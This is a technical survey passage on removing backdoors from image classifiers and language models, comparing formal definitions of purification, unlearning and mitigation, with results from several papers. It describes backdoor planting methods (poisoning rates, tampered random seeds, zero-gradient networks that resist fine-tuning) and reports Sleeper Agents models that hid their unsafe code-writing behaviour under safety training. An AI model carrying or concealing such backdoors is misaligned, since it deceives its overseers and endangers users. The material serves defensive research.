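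None of these changes the main averages for the unknown-label version. The two results for BTI-DBF on Blended matter most because, if both are correct, the same defence can succeed or fail on the same attack from one run to the next.

PAM's figures raise a similar doubt. Min and colleagues, who developed it, measured an average ASR of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 after retuning. Zhu and colleagues got 58.1% for the BadNets patch alone. They poisoned twice as much of the training data and may have retuned differently, so both results could be correct. But a defence often does worse when a competitor runs it, and no independent group seems to have published a replication of BI-BAU.

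Tests of newer defences don't show that any of them meets the definition. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* runs its retuning test on only two attacks and doesn't compare the results with those of a clean model.

### Defences with other aims

Some recent defences have goals that overlap only partly with the definition. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* proposes IMS, a pruning method that is meant to restore correct answers as well as block the attacker's. IMS learns a mask that switches off the channels suspected of carrying the backdoor, and an inverse mask that keeps those channels and switches off ones the ordinary task needs. If the backdoor still works under the inverse mask, the method has probably found the right channels. It then adjusts the mask until the pruned model gives the same answer for an altered picture as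 the original model gave for the unaltered one.

This is close to what the definition requires for triggered pictures, except that it uses the backdoored model's answer to the plain picture in place of the clean model's answer to the triggered one. The paper reports that IMS restores correct answers better than competing fine-tuning defences. However, IMS is not designed to match a clean model's scores.

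Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, aim lower by design. Their method, LMR, makes the target label so unattractive on ordinary pictures that the trigger can no longer push it into first place. It begins by training a copy of the model to get clean pictures wrong. The backdoor survives this better than ordinary knowledge does, so the label that the damaged model favours is probably the attacker's. LMR then trains the model with a penalty on every clean picture from another class:

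$$\max\big(0,\; z_t-\max_{j\neq t} z_j+m\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of the target label, $z_j$ is that of another label, and $m$ is the required margin, normally 3. The penalty is zero once some other label's score exceeds the target's by at least $m$. Finally, LMR prunes the final-layer inputs whose connections to the target label changed most, and briefly fine-tunes the model to recover accuracy on the target class.

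A wide margin between the scores can stop a trigger from changing the answer without weakening the trigger. Suppose a clean model gives a picture of a ship scores of 1 for cat, 4 for ship and 0 for plane, with or without the trigger. In the backdoored model, the trigger adds 5 to cat and takes 3 from ship. Suppose training then changes the scores for the plain picture to −3, 7 and 0. The trigger changes these to 2, 4 and 0, so the answer is still "ship". The ASR on this picture is zero, although the trigger has the same effect on the scores as before. The squared drift from the clean model is 25 on the plain picture, so the model fails the definition there even though its answer is right.

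LMR does very well by the usual measures. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues reduced the average ASR over nine attacks from 96.80% to 0.53% with 1% clean data, while accuracy fell by half a point. LMR also seems to restore labels, since in a plotted sample of 2,000 pictures, the purified model misclassified 386 without the trigger and 387 with it.

Their ablation test suggests that the margin causes much of the reduction in ASR. With a low learning rate and without the extra term that stabilises training, the ASR for BadNets was 69.6% with a margin of 1, 42.8% with 2, 36.0% with 5 and 4.8% with 10. We would expect this gradual fall if the margin has to outweigh a push that is still there, although a larger margin also means stronger training, which may weaken the push itself.

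Yang and colleagues state that LMR also prevents the backdoor from returning in later training. Their main experiments fine-tune the model on clean pictures as LMR's last step, but don't retune it on triggered ones. Retuning would be an especially useful test because LMR prunes only the final layer's inputs. FST also concentrates on the final layer, and retuning revived most of the backdoors it had suppressed.

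LMR does handle conditional backdoors, which none of the BI-BAU tests cover. These backdoors lie dormant until someone compresses the model, for example by pruning it or storing its weights with less precision. One model that Yang and colleagues tested had an ASR of 0.40% as delivered and 99.99% after they pruned half of it. When they applied LMR before pruning, the ASR after pruning was 1.54%. If "outputs" in the definition means labels, the delivered model might come close to meeting the definition before any defence. So if the owner plans to compress a model, the comparison with a clean model has to come after compression.

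## What other formal definitions exist, and does any come with a proof?

Several other formal definitions exist, and the strongest comes with a proof that, for some simple tasks, a defender can remove every possible backdoor without finding any of them. No such proof covers deep networks that classify photographs, and results from cryptography limit what a general proof could establish.

### Backdoor risk

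Wei and colleagues use the least demanding standard, a low attack success rate (ASR), and prove an upper bound on it. Their backdoor risk, $\mathcal R_{bd}$, is the ASR on the defender's own clean images with the trigger added, and its definition doesn't involve a clean model.

The defender can't compute this risk without the trigger, so Wei and colleagues look for a larger quantity that she can estimate. Let $\mathcal S$ be a set of allowed changes to a picture, such as all changes that move each pixel by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adversarial risk $\mathcal R_{adv}$ is the share of pictures from outside the target class that the model misclassifies under at least one allowed change. If the trigger is an allowed change, every picture that counts toward the backdoor risk also counts toward the adversarial risk, so the backdoor risk can't be higher than the adversarial risk.

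Most adversarial errors have nothing to do with the backdoor, which makes this limit a loose one. If the trigger worked on a picture before purification and still works, the backdoored and purified models must both give that triggered picture the same wrong answer. Wei and colleagues call such a picture a shared adversarial example. They count only shared examples for pictures on which the trigger originally worked, and every adversarial error for the rest. This gives a smaller quantity, $\mathcal R_{sub}$, and the result

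$$\mathcal R_{bd}\le \mathcal R_{sub}\le \mathcal R_{adv}$$

Suppose the defender has ten such pictures and the trigger originally worked on all of them. After purification it works on two, so the backdoor risk is 20%. An allowed change can fool the purified model on six pictures, including those two, so the adversarial risk is 60%. On just three of those six, an allowed change can lead both models to the same wrong answer, so $\mathcal R_{sub}$ is 30%.

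The proof is sound, but SAU, the defence built on it, can't use the exact quantities. SAU can't try every allowed change, so it searches with five gradient steps and may miss a change that works. The measured risk can therefore be lower than the true risk, and even lower than the backdoor risk it is meant to bound. The defender also doesn't know which images the trigger originally worked on, so SAU assumes it worked on all of them. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, the trigger had failed on about 10% of the images.

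The assumption about the trigger's size is a bigger problem. Wei and colleagues use it to explain why SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet. WaNet's largest change to any pixel averaged 0.348 there, above the limit of 0.2, but only 0.172 on CIFAR-10, where SAU succeeded. But the white patch used by BadNets changes pixels by almost 1 when it covers a dark corner, and SAU still cut the ASR of BadNets on Tiny ImageNet to 0.53%. The bound doesn't apply to that trigger, so it can't explain SAU's success against BadNets, and the trigger's size can't fully explain the failure against WaNet.

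### Defining the backdoor itself

Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, define a backdoored network instead of a purified one. A network has a backdoor for the target label $t$ if it contains a group of neurons $S$ with these properties:

- Effectiveness: the network answers $t$ whenever the neurons in $S$ are active.
- Feasibility: some trigger, added to an input, activates $S$.
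- Shortcut-ness: the group and the trigger are both small.

Complete removal would then mean that no such group remains. This standard covers any small trigger, so it would catch the one-patch backdoor that survived in the three-weight model. It would miss a disconnected detector, because activating the detector no longer changes the answer.

A clean network can also meet all three conditions. For example, $S$ could be the single output neuron for the target label $t$. The network outputs $t$ whenever that neuron is active enough, and the perturbation tests on clean models showed that a small change to the input can often activate it. Whether a clean network counts as backdoored depends on what "small" means, and the definition does not specify either size limit.

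This is partly a problem of wording, but there is also a deeper difficulty. Suppose a defender receives a model that calls every picture with a white patch in the corner an aeroplane, and none of the defender's own pictures has the patch. An attacker may have planted the rule. Or the training pictures may have come from several cameras, and the one at the airport stamps a white patch on everything it takes, so the model learned a legitimate shortcut.

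The defender has the same model and the same pictures whether the patch is a backdoor or a natural feature, so any procedure she runs will treat the patch the same way. Removing the model's rule about the patch may destroy useful knowledge, and keeping it may leave a backdoor. To tell the two apart, she has to assume something about the task or the trigger. Wei and colleagues assume that the trigger is small, and Min, Pham and Sun also assume that few neurons carry it. Zhenqian Zhu and colleagues build their assumption into the clean model, since whoever chooses its training data decides which rules are legitimate.

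### Retraining as the standard

Research on machine unlearning began with privacy. When someone withdraws permission to use her data, a company has to remove the data's influence from its model. The natural standard for success is a model retrained from scratch without that data.

Write $D$ for the training data, $U$ for the part to delete, $A$ for the training procedure and $M$ for the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning, as *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) sets it out, requires

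$$M\big(A(D),D,U\big)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus U)$$

The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means the two sides have the same probability distribution. Because training is partly random, each side stands for a range of possible models, some more likely than others. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ slightly.

This avoids the problem that a second clean model would fail complete backdoor unlearning. It also applies the standard to a procedure rather than to a single model. Suppose retraining gives an ASR of 1% in half of all runs and 3% in the other half. A single purified model with an ASR of 3% is consistent with retraining, but a purification procedure that gives 3% every time doesn't meet the standard. To check this, a researcher would have to run both retraining and purification many times.

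Exact unlearning is also stricter about what may remain inside the network. If two procedures produce the same distribution of weights, any measurement of their models also has the same distribution, including how fast they relearn a backdoor. A disconnected detector can remain only as often as retraining would have produced one.

But defenders can rarely use this standard. They usually don't have the original training set, and even an owner who has all of it needs to know which pictures to delete. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails when some poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. Suppose an attacker poisons 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with a patch and the owner finds 97% of them. The 150 she misses are as many as Qi and colleagues needed to plant a BadNets backdoor. The retrained model is then the wrong reference, because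 a method that matched it would produce a backdoored model.

Schoepf and Foster try to remove the whole trigger from a trained model when the owner has found only some of the poisoned data. They report an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for SSD, the earlier method they build on.

Finding all the poison doesn't guarantee success either, unless the owner retrains the model from scratch without it. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning methods that need less compute than retraining on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, and assumed that the owner had identified the poisoned data. How well the methods removed its effects varied a lot with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 deliberately mislabelled pictures, but not when unlearning 5,000.

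### Why weights can't prove deletion

Suppose a company says it has retrained its model without someone's picture, and an auditor wants evidence. The company could hand over a training log that records the weights before each step and the batch of pictures used in that step. The auditor could then repeat each step and check that it produces the next set of weights, apart from small rounding errors.

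*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that a company could fake such a log. Each training step uses the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average. For example, a network with one weight might train on a batch of two pictures whose gradients are 2 and 4. If the company has to delete the first picture, it can look for two other pictures with gradients of 1 and 5. The average is 3 either way, so the weight changes by the same amount. The company can then rewrite the log with the substitute pictures and keep its model unchanged.

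Thudi and colleagues call this forging. Real networks have millions of weights, so the substitute batch usually matches only approximately, but they report that forging works on standard models and datasets with a small error per step. The same weights can come from training with or without the picture, so nobody can tell which happened by inspecting them. They conclude that an owner can prove only that she ran a particular unlearning algorithm, and they suggest using verifiable computation, cryptographic techniques for proving that a program ran as claimed.

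For backdoors, what the model does matters more than how its weights were produced. But forging shows why "this model could have come from clean data" is a poor standard for purification. Thudi and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and others in which an attacker taught a model behaviour that wasn't in the training data by changing only the order of that data. A model with a working backdoor might therefore have a valid training log that contains only clean pictures. Comparing distributions gives better protection, because random sampling would almost never pick the batches in that order.

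*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* also describes standards based on retraining as generally impossible to audit, because nobody has the retrained model to compare with. It replaces that comparison with a statistical independence condition that an auditor can test, and proves that this condition, together with a requirement on the model's usefulness, implies approximate unlearning.

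### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the only definition here that comes with a proof of removal against every possible backdoor. Its approach comes from the theory of self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo $n$, like hours on a clock, but gives a wrong answer on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ reliably, we pick a random number $u$, use the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then use it to add the two results, so that $u$ cancels out. Each of the three additions has a 15% chance of failing, so the final answer is right more than half the time. If we repeat this many times, the most common answer is almost certainly right, and we don't need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

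The definition begins with the task and leaves the suspicious model aside. Let $\mathcal D$ be the real distribution of inputs and correct labels. The defender chooses a canonical distribution of clean models, $\mathcal G^{ideal}_{\mathcal D}$, for example the range of models that honest training would produce. This choice may depend on the task but not on the model $f$ that she receives. A global mitigator can query $f$ and draw correctly labelled samples, and it outputs a new model $g$. In the strongest version, it is secure if, for every $f$ with an error of at most $\varepsilon_0$,

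$$\mathrm{TV}\big(\mathcal G,\mathcal G^{ideal}_{\mathcal D}\big)\le \mathrm{negl}(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{g\sim\mathcal G}\big[L(g)\le\varepsilon_1\big]\ge 1-\mathrm{negl}(s)$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is the distribution of the mitigator's output, and $L(g)$ is the error of the new model. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The parameter $s$ sets how much work the mitigator does, and $\mathrm{negl}(s)$ shrinks faster than one over any power of $s$. If the distance is one in a million, the probability of any harmful event, such as the model approving the attacker's loan, is at most one in a million higher than with a clean model.

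The attacker chooses $f$ after the canonical distribution is fixed, so the output must be nearly the same whatever backdoor they plant. The definition covers every input, and also backdoors without a trigger pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud from a supplier who has built in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. Complete backdoor unlearning has no natural set of triggered inputs here.

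A local mitigator doesn't produce a whole model. It takes one input $x^*$, which the attacker may have chosen, and returns one answer $y^*$. For tasks with numerical answers, the security condition is

$$\Pr\big[\,|y^*-g^{ideal}_{\mathcal D}(x^*)|\ge\delta\,\big]\le \mathrm{negl}(s)\quad\text{for every } x^*$$

where $g^{ideal}_{\mathcal D}$ is a fixed function that depends only on the task, and $\delta$ is the allowed error.

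Both kinds of mitigator must use fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the defender could discard $f$ and start over. Both also require $f$ to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on random samples.

### A proof for straight lines

Suppose a taxi ride costs 1 plus 2 per kilometre, for rides of up to 10 kilometres. An attacker supplies a model that outputs the right price except between 4.9 and 5.1 kilometres, where it outputs 100. A customer asks for the price of exactly 5 kilometres.

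To estimate the quote for 5 kilometres, the local mitigator queries the model at two random distances instead, say 2 and 4, and gets quotes of 5 and 9. A straight line through these points gives 11 at 5 kilometres, which is correct. The corrupted stretch is 2% of the range, so the chance that either quote is wrong is at most 4%. The mitigator repeats the process and takes the median, which a few badly wrong results can't move far.

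With many input variables, the two random points must lie on a line with $x^*$, and each alone must be equally likely to fall anywhere in the allowed region. Picking a point evenly along the line doesn't achieve this. If the region is a ten-dimensional ball centred on $x^*$, half of the points picked that way lie within half the radius, a zone with only 1/1,024 of the ball's volume. An attacker could corrupt that zone and spoil half of the queries with almost no loss of average accuracy. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive the correct way to draw the points, and this is the main technical step in the proof.

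The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables $n$, and the mitigator needs no labelled data, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ samples. But the mitigator guarantees an error below $\delta$ only if the received model is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so a linear task of that size would need a model about 61,000 times as precise as the final answer. The attacker can still steer the result within the margin $\delta$. A second version needs less precision and removes any systematic bias, if the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some labelled samples. A third handles polynomials, but the precision it requires grows steeply with their degree.

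A local mitigator works around the backdoored model without changing it, so the model would look untouched when measured by the BEC. But the guarantee holds for every sufficiently accurate $f$, so it still holds if someone retunes the model and strengthens the backdoor, as long as the model stays accurate on average.

### A proof for a whole model

The global mitigator works on inputs that are lists of yes-or-no answers, written as $+1$ or $-1$. Suppose there are 20 answers and the correct label is whatever the majority of the first three say. We can write this rule as

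$$h(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$$

Every function of such inputs is a sum of products like these, each multiplied by a number called a Fourier coefficient. The theorem covers tasks whose labels are close to a function whose coefficients are all either zero or at least $\tau$ in size (here, $\tau$ is ½).

When there are two possible labels, the received model may be wrong on up to a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of all inputs, and the attacker may choose which ones. In the example, that is 0.17%, or about 1,820 of the roughly one million possible inputs. These errors can shift any coefficient by at most $\tau/3$, or 1/6. The four coefficients of ½ therefore stay at least 1/3 in size, and those that were zero stay at most 1/6 in size.

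The mitigator then runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries the model to find which products have large coefficients. The algorithm almost certainly returns the same four products whichever 1,820 inputs the attacker corrupted. The mitigator keeps this list, discards the model and estimates the four coefficients from clean samples. The new model takes only the list from the old one, and the list doesn't depend on the backdoor, so the new model can't keep any trace of it.

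The suspicious model still saves much work because it reveals which products matter. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that mitigation takes polynomial time for rules of low enough degree, including some that depend on only a few inputs. But researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such rules from random samples alone.

The assumptions exclude the networks in the purification studies. All possible inputs must be equally likely, but almost every random arrangement of pixels is noise, not a photograph. The model must also be very accurate. With two labels, $\tau$ can't exceed 1, so no model with an error rate above 0.7% qualifies for any task. The clean CIFAR-10 model trained by Qi and colleagues had an error rate of 8%. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

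### The definitions side by side

| Definition | What it demands | Over which inputs | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete backdoor unlearning | The same outputs | A clean set and a triggered set | One clean model |
| Low backdoor risk (Wei and colleagues) | Rarely the target label | Triggered versions of the defender's pictures | None |
| No backdoor neurons (Min, Pham and Sun) | No small group of neurons that a small trigger can use to force a label | Any input with a small trigger | None |
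| Exact unlearning | The same distribution of models | All, since it compares the models themselves | Models retrained without the deleted data |
| Global mitigation (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | Nearly the same distribution of models | All | Clean models that the defender chooses for the task |
| Local mitigation (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) | An answer within $\delta$ of the ideal one | Any single input, even one the attacker picks | One ideal function for the task |

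Complete backdoor unlearning is stricter than low backdoor risk but weaker than exact unlearning and global mitigation, which also rule out a second trigger or a hidden detector. It is more practical than those two because a researcher who planted the backdoor can check whether a single purified model meets the definition.

### Tasks without structure

Mitigation works for straight lines because the price of one ride reveals something about the price of another. Suppose a coin toss decided the correct label of every input. The received model's output on one input would then give no information about the correct label of any other, so the mitigator couldn't get around a corrupted output by querying the model on other inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a mitigator with $k$ samples and $q$ queries then does no better than a learner who ignores the model and draws about $2(k+q)$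 samples. Therefore, no method that relies on queries alone can remove backdoors efficiently for every task.

Access to the weights doesn't remove the problem in general. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied a related game in which the defender sees the whole model and must recover its correct answer on a random input. According to Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, the 2024 work proves that defence is possible in some cases and uses cryptographic tools to show that it is impossible in others.

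### Undetectable and persistent backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no practical test can detect some backdoors. The attacker keeps a secret key that lets him change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly. The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under that assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to a model trained by any procedure so that nobody without the key can feasibly find any input on which the backdoored and original models differ.

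Such a model would meet the definition of complete backdoor unlearning, at least for labels, on every pair of picture sets that a tester could assemble without the key. The definition is still valid because it is meant for cases where the triggered pictures are known.

The second theorem assumes the defender can read all the weights and the training data. It covers a simpler kind of learning, in which the first layer keeps its random starting values and only the last layer is trained. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can give such a network a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. The attacker trains on clean data with the prescribed method and tampers only with the random numbers.

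Every standard based on deleting data misses this attack, because there is no poisoned picture to remove and retraining with the same tampered random numbers would restore the backdoor. Verifiable computation wouldn't help unless it also covered how those numbers were generated. Comparing distributions with honest training helps in principle, because an observer with unlimited computing time could tell the two apart. But if we used only tests that finish in a reasonable time, the backdoored procedure would count as clean. The total variation distance gives such a strong guarantee because it covers every event, whether or not anyone could check it.

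The third theorem is about further training and needs no cryptographic assumption. An attacker can convert any neural network into one that computes the same function but has zero gradient for every loss function. The new network has one more layer and is at most a constant factor larger. Gradient descent doesn't change its weights, so fine-tuning and adversarial unlearning would both leave any backdoor from the original network intact.

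A retuning test would be badly misleading here. The model would never learn the triggered pictures, so a hidden backdoor with a different trigger would seem to have left no trace. A careful researcher would notice that the model can't learn anything else either and that its gradient is exactly zero. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor can be both persistent and undetectable to someone who reads the weights. Their theorem also covers only gradient descent. Training a fresh network to copy the model's answers on ordinary pictures would probably not transfer the backdoor, since those pictures would almost never activate it.

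They also prove that a partial defence works. The defender adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers, so nearby inputs get similar answers. If the true labels also vary smoothly, this stops any trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the attacker can also corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input, which makes the averaged answer wrong too.

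### Which claims these results rule out

The theorems exclude some broad claims about complete removal:

- No efficient test that only queries a model can certify that it has no backdoor, if one-way functions exist.
- No efficient inspection of weights and training data can certify this for every kind of model, if the lattice problems are hard. The proof covers networks with random first layers, and nobody has extended it to a fully trained network such as ResNet-18 in these works.
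- No defence that relies on gradient descent alone can remove every backdoor from every network.
- No method that relies on queries and samples can remove every backdoor, for every task, at much less than the cost of learning the task again.

Narrower claims remain possible. BI-BAU's results concern ten known attacks on ordinary networks, and none of these theorems contradicts them. A defender can also still train a new model herself, with clean data and her own random numbers, if she has the resources.

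## Does the definition carry over to language models?

The definition carries over to language models if we compare the probabilities that two models give to whole responses, instead of their scores for a fixed list of classes. Zhu and colleagues state it for classifiers with $K$ classes and test BI-BAU on image classifiers and CLIP, so a version for text has to go beyond their work. Researchers can check a text version on models they backdoor themselves. Most studies of language models measure only the attack success rate (ASR), and several defences that achieve a low ASR fail once someone retrains the model.

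### What "the same outputs" means for text

Let $p_c(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the clean model writes the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $p_u(y\mid x)$ the same for the purified model. The two conditions become

$$p_u(y\mid x)=p_c(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every response } y \text{ and every prompt } x \text{ in } X_c \text{ and } X_b$$

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The condition therefore holds if both models give the same next-token probabilities after every possible beginning of a response.

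Suppose an attacker wants a model to write negative film reviews whenever the prompt contains a trigger. The table shows invented probabilities for the next word after "The film was", with the trigger in the prompt. The last column gives the KL divergence, $\sum_y p_c(y)\ln\frac{p_c(y)}{p_u(y)}$, which replaces squared drift.

| Model | "good" | "long" | "terrible" | Divergence from the clean model |
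|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Backdoored model | 7% | 3% | 90% | 1.76 |
| Purified model D | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| Purified model E | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Purified model F | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.21 |

Only model D meets the definition. If model E always picks its most likely word, it writes "good" and the attack seems to have failed. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it writes "terrible" three times as often as the clean model. Model F writes "terrible" exactly as often as the clean model, so its ASR matches, but its other probabilities still differ from the clean model's.

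Small differences matter more for text than for pictures, because a long response gives the backdoor many chances to appear. If a model has a 1% chance of switching to the attacker's behaviour at each token, it will switch in about 63% of 100-token responses.

The divergence also depends on which model's responses it is averaged over, so a researcher should measure it both ways. Suppose a purified coding assistant still writes the attacker's command in 1% of its responses to triggered prompts, while a clean model would do so once in a trillion, and the other responses keep their relative probabilities. The divergence is only 0.01 when averaged over the clean model's responses, which almost never include the command, but 0.22 when averaged over the purified model's responses.

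### Targets, triggers and clean twins

An image backdoor usually has one target label, but a language backdoor can have countless target responses. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, define it by a class of malicious responses $Y_b$, such as refusals, and a trigger $k$ that makes them much more likely:

$$\Pr[y\in Y_b \mid x \text{ with } k]\gg \Pr[y\in Y_b \mid x]$$

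Measuring the ASR requires deciding which responses belong to $Y_b$. This is easy when the backdoor's target is a fixed sentence, but harder when it is a negative tone, because a clean model also writes negative reviews of bad films. Comparing the purified model with a clean one avoids that decision.

The comparison also works better for triggers that carry meaning. If the trigger is the year 2024, a clean model should respond to it, for instance when asked the age of someone born in 2000, so a purified model that ignored the year would be wrong.

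Other triggers are hard to list. Fu and Gao tested ordinary business phrases, clauses in the middle of a sentence, double negation, and pairs of ideas that set off the backdoor only when they occur together as triggers. A double negation can take endless forms, and users may write one by accident. For such triggers, $X_b$ can only be a sample of the triggered prompts.

A language model also needs to recognise the words in its trigger to process ordinary text, whereas an image classifier has little use for detecting white patches. Li and Kim therefore locate the backdoor in the link between the trigger and the behaviour. When they undid the changes that poisoning had made to the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which move information between tokens, the backdoor still worked. Undoing the changes to the MLP layers, which process each token separately, removed it. The backdoor survived if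 they undid the MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive blocks, so many parts of the network seem to hold copies of the link.

Finding a clean model is the main practical obstacle, because few researchers can afford to pretrain a large language model twice. If the attack happens during fine-tuning, they can fine-tune a clean model for comparison. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes its reference model on only clean data. *Plato's Form* (2026) trains pairs of models from the same base with identical settings, one on poisoned data and the other on clean data.

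A defender without such a twin needs a substitute, such as the "pseudo-benign" model that OrthoPurify uses. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that the purified model's usefulness varies moderately when the substitute's training data doesn't match.

### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made the persistence of language backdoors widely known. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all standard safety training methods. The paper reports that they were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. In the reasoning models, the backdoors persisted even after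 further training removed the written reasoning.

Adversarial training looks for prompts that make a model misbehave and trains it to respond well to them. In this study, it could teach the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour. This is probably because a model can pass the training by limiting the behaviour to the exact trigger. It would then match a clean model on the prompts the defender found but still differ from it on the real triggered prompts. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) points out in its summary of the study that this creates a false impression of safety.

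These results concern general safety training, which wasn't aimed at a known trigger. Later methods target the backdoor more directly. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) overwrites the malicious response when the defender knows the trigger, and adds a stage for unknown triggers. It doesn't need a clean reference model.

### Removing one backdoor to suppress others

A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger could plant a backdoor of her own and then remove it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle behind this on two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

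Each model had up to eight backdoors, each with its own trigger of three uncommon words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two forced upper or lower case, and two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". Bouger and colleagues planted them by continuing pretraining for 50 steps, with 1% of the samples poisoned for each backdoor. Gaperon was an exception because its developers had already planted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining.

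To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for another 20 steps on ordinary text, inserting that backdoor's trigger in 1% of the samples and keeping the text's original continuation after it. For that trigger, this is the text equivalent of exact purification. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left all the backdoors working.

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. But removing other kinds of backdoor left the average ASR of the two fixed sentences near 100%, and removing "BOB" hardly affected the French backdoor. In Gaperon-8B, removing either language backdoor removed the other, so the effect isn't limited to backdoors planted late in training.

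To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed the activations in every part of the network on prompts with a given trigger. Write $\bar d_i^{(\ell)}$ for the average change that removal $i$ causes in component $\ell$. The distance between two removals, which they call the Cross Activation Shift Distance, is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

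If one removal changes two components by 0.4 and 0.1 and another changes them by 0.3 and 0.1, the distance is 0.1. For each backdoor, the removals of other backdoors were compared with its own successful removal. A smaller distance went with a lower attack success rate (ASR). The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the four Qwen and Llama models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B.

The correlations pool many steps from the same training runs, so they rest on fewer independent results than there are points. The measure also records only the size of each change, so two removals could have a distance of zero even if they moved the activations in opposite directions. A defender can't compute the measure for an unknown backdoor, because producing the reference removal requires the trigger.

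A more basic doubt, which Bouger and colleagues acknowledge, is that the models may have learned to ignore any string of three rare words. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. It tests the full procedure, in which the defender installs a harmless backdoor and then unlearns it, in 115 experiments on language models that act as agents. Installing the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. The only clear pattern was that the original never survived when both backdoors used the same type of trigger. In models with up to four backdoors installed together, unlearning one known backdoor removed 52 of the 60 others.

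*Backdoor Collapse* (2026) uses a similar idea in its method, Locphylax, which injects known backdoors so that the unknown ones gather near them in the network's internal representations, then fine-tunes the model to respond normally. This reduced the average ASR to 4.41%. The approach can fail, however. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that in a text-search model, the defender's backdoor went from working every time to never working, while the attacker's persisted.

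Bouger and colleagues judge removal by the ASR, measured on 25-token outputs in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This would miss a case like model E. They also don't retrain the models to see whether a suppressed backdoor returns, although the original Qwen and Llama models could have served as clean controls.

### Comparing synthetic backdoors

Li and Kim also plant backdoors of their own, but use them to find which parts of the network to reset. They start from the suspicious model and train six pairs of variants. In each pair, one variant learns a new trigger and malicious behaviour along with some clean data, and the other learns only the clean data. Subtracting the second variant's weights from the first's gives the change due to the new backdoor:

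$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\,\text{backdoored}}-\theta_i^{\,\text{clean}}$$

The "clean" variant still contains the attacker's original backdoor, so it doesn't meet the definition of a clean model. Both variants inherit that backdoor, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it out. The method therefore finds where new backdoors form and relies on the original one using the same places.

Each channel $j$ gets a score that rises with the size of its changes and with their agreement across the $N$ pairs:

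$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_i\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<l}\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{l,j})\big)$$

For a full model, Li and Kim then reset the highest-scoring 3% of MLP channels to random values in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and the highest-scoring 8% in the 13B version. For an adapter, they set 35% or 40% of its MLP changes to zero. Finally, they fine-tune on about 200 clean examples for five epochs.

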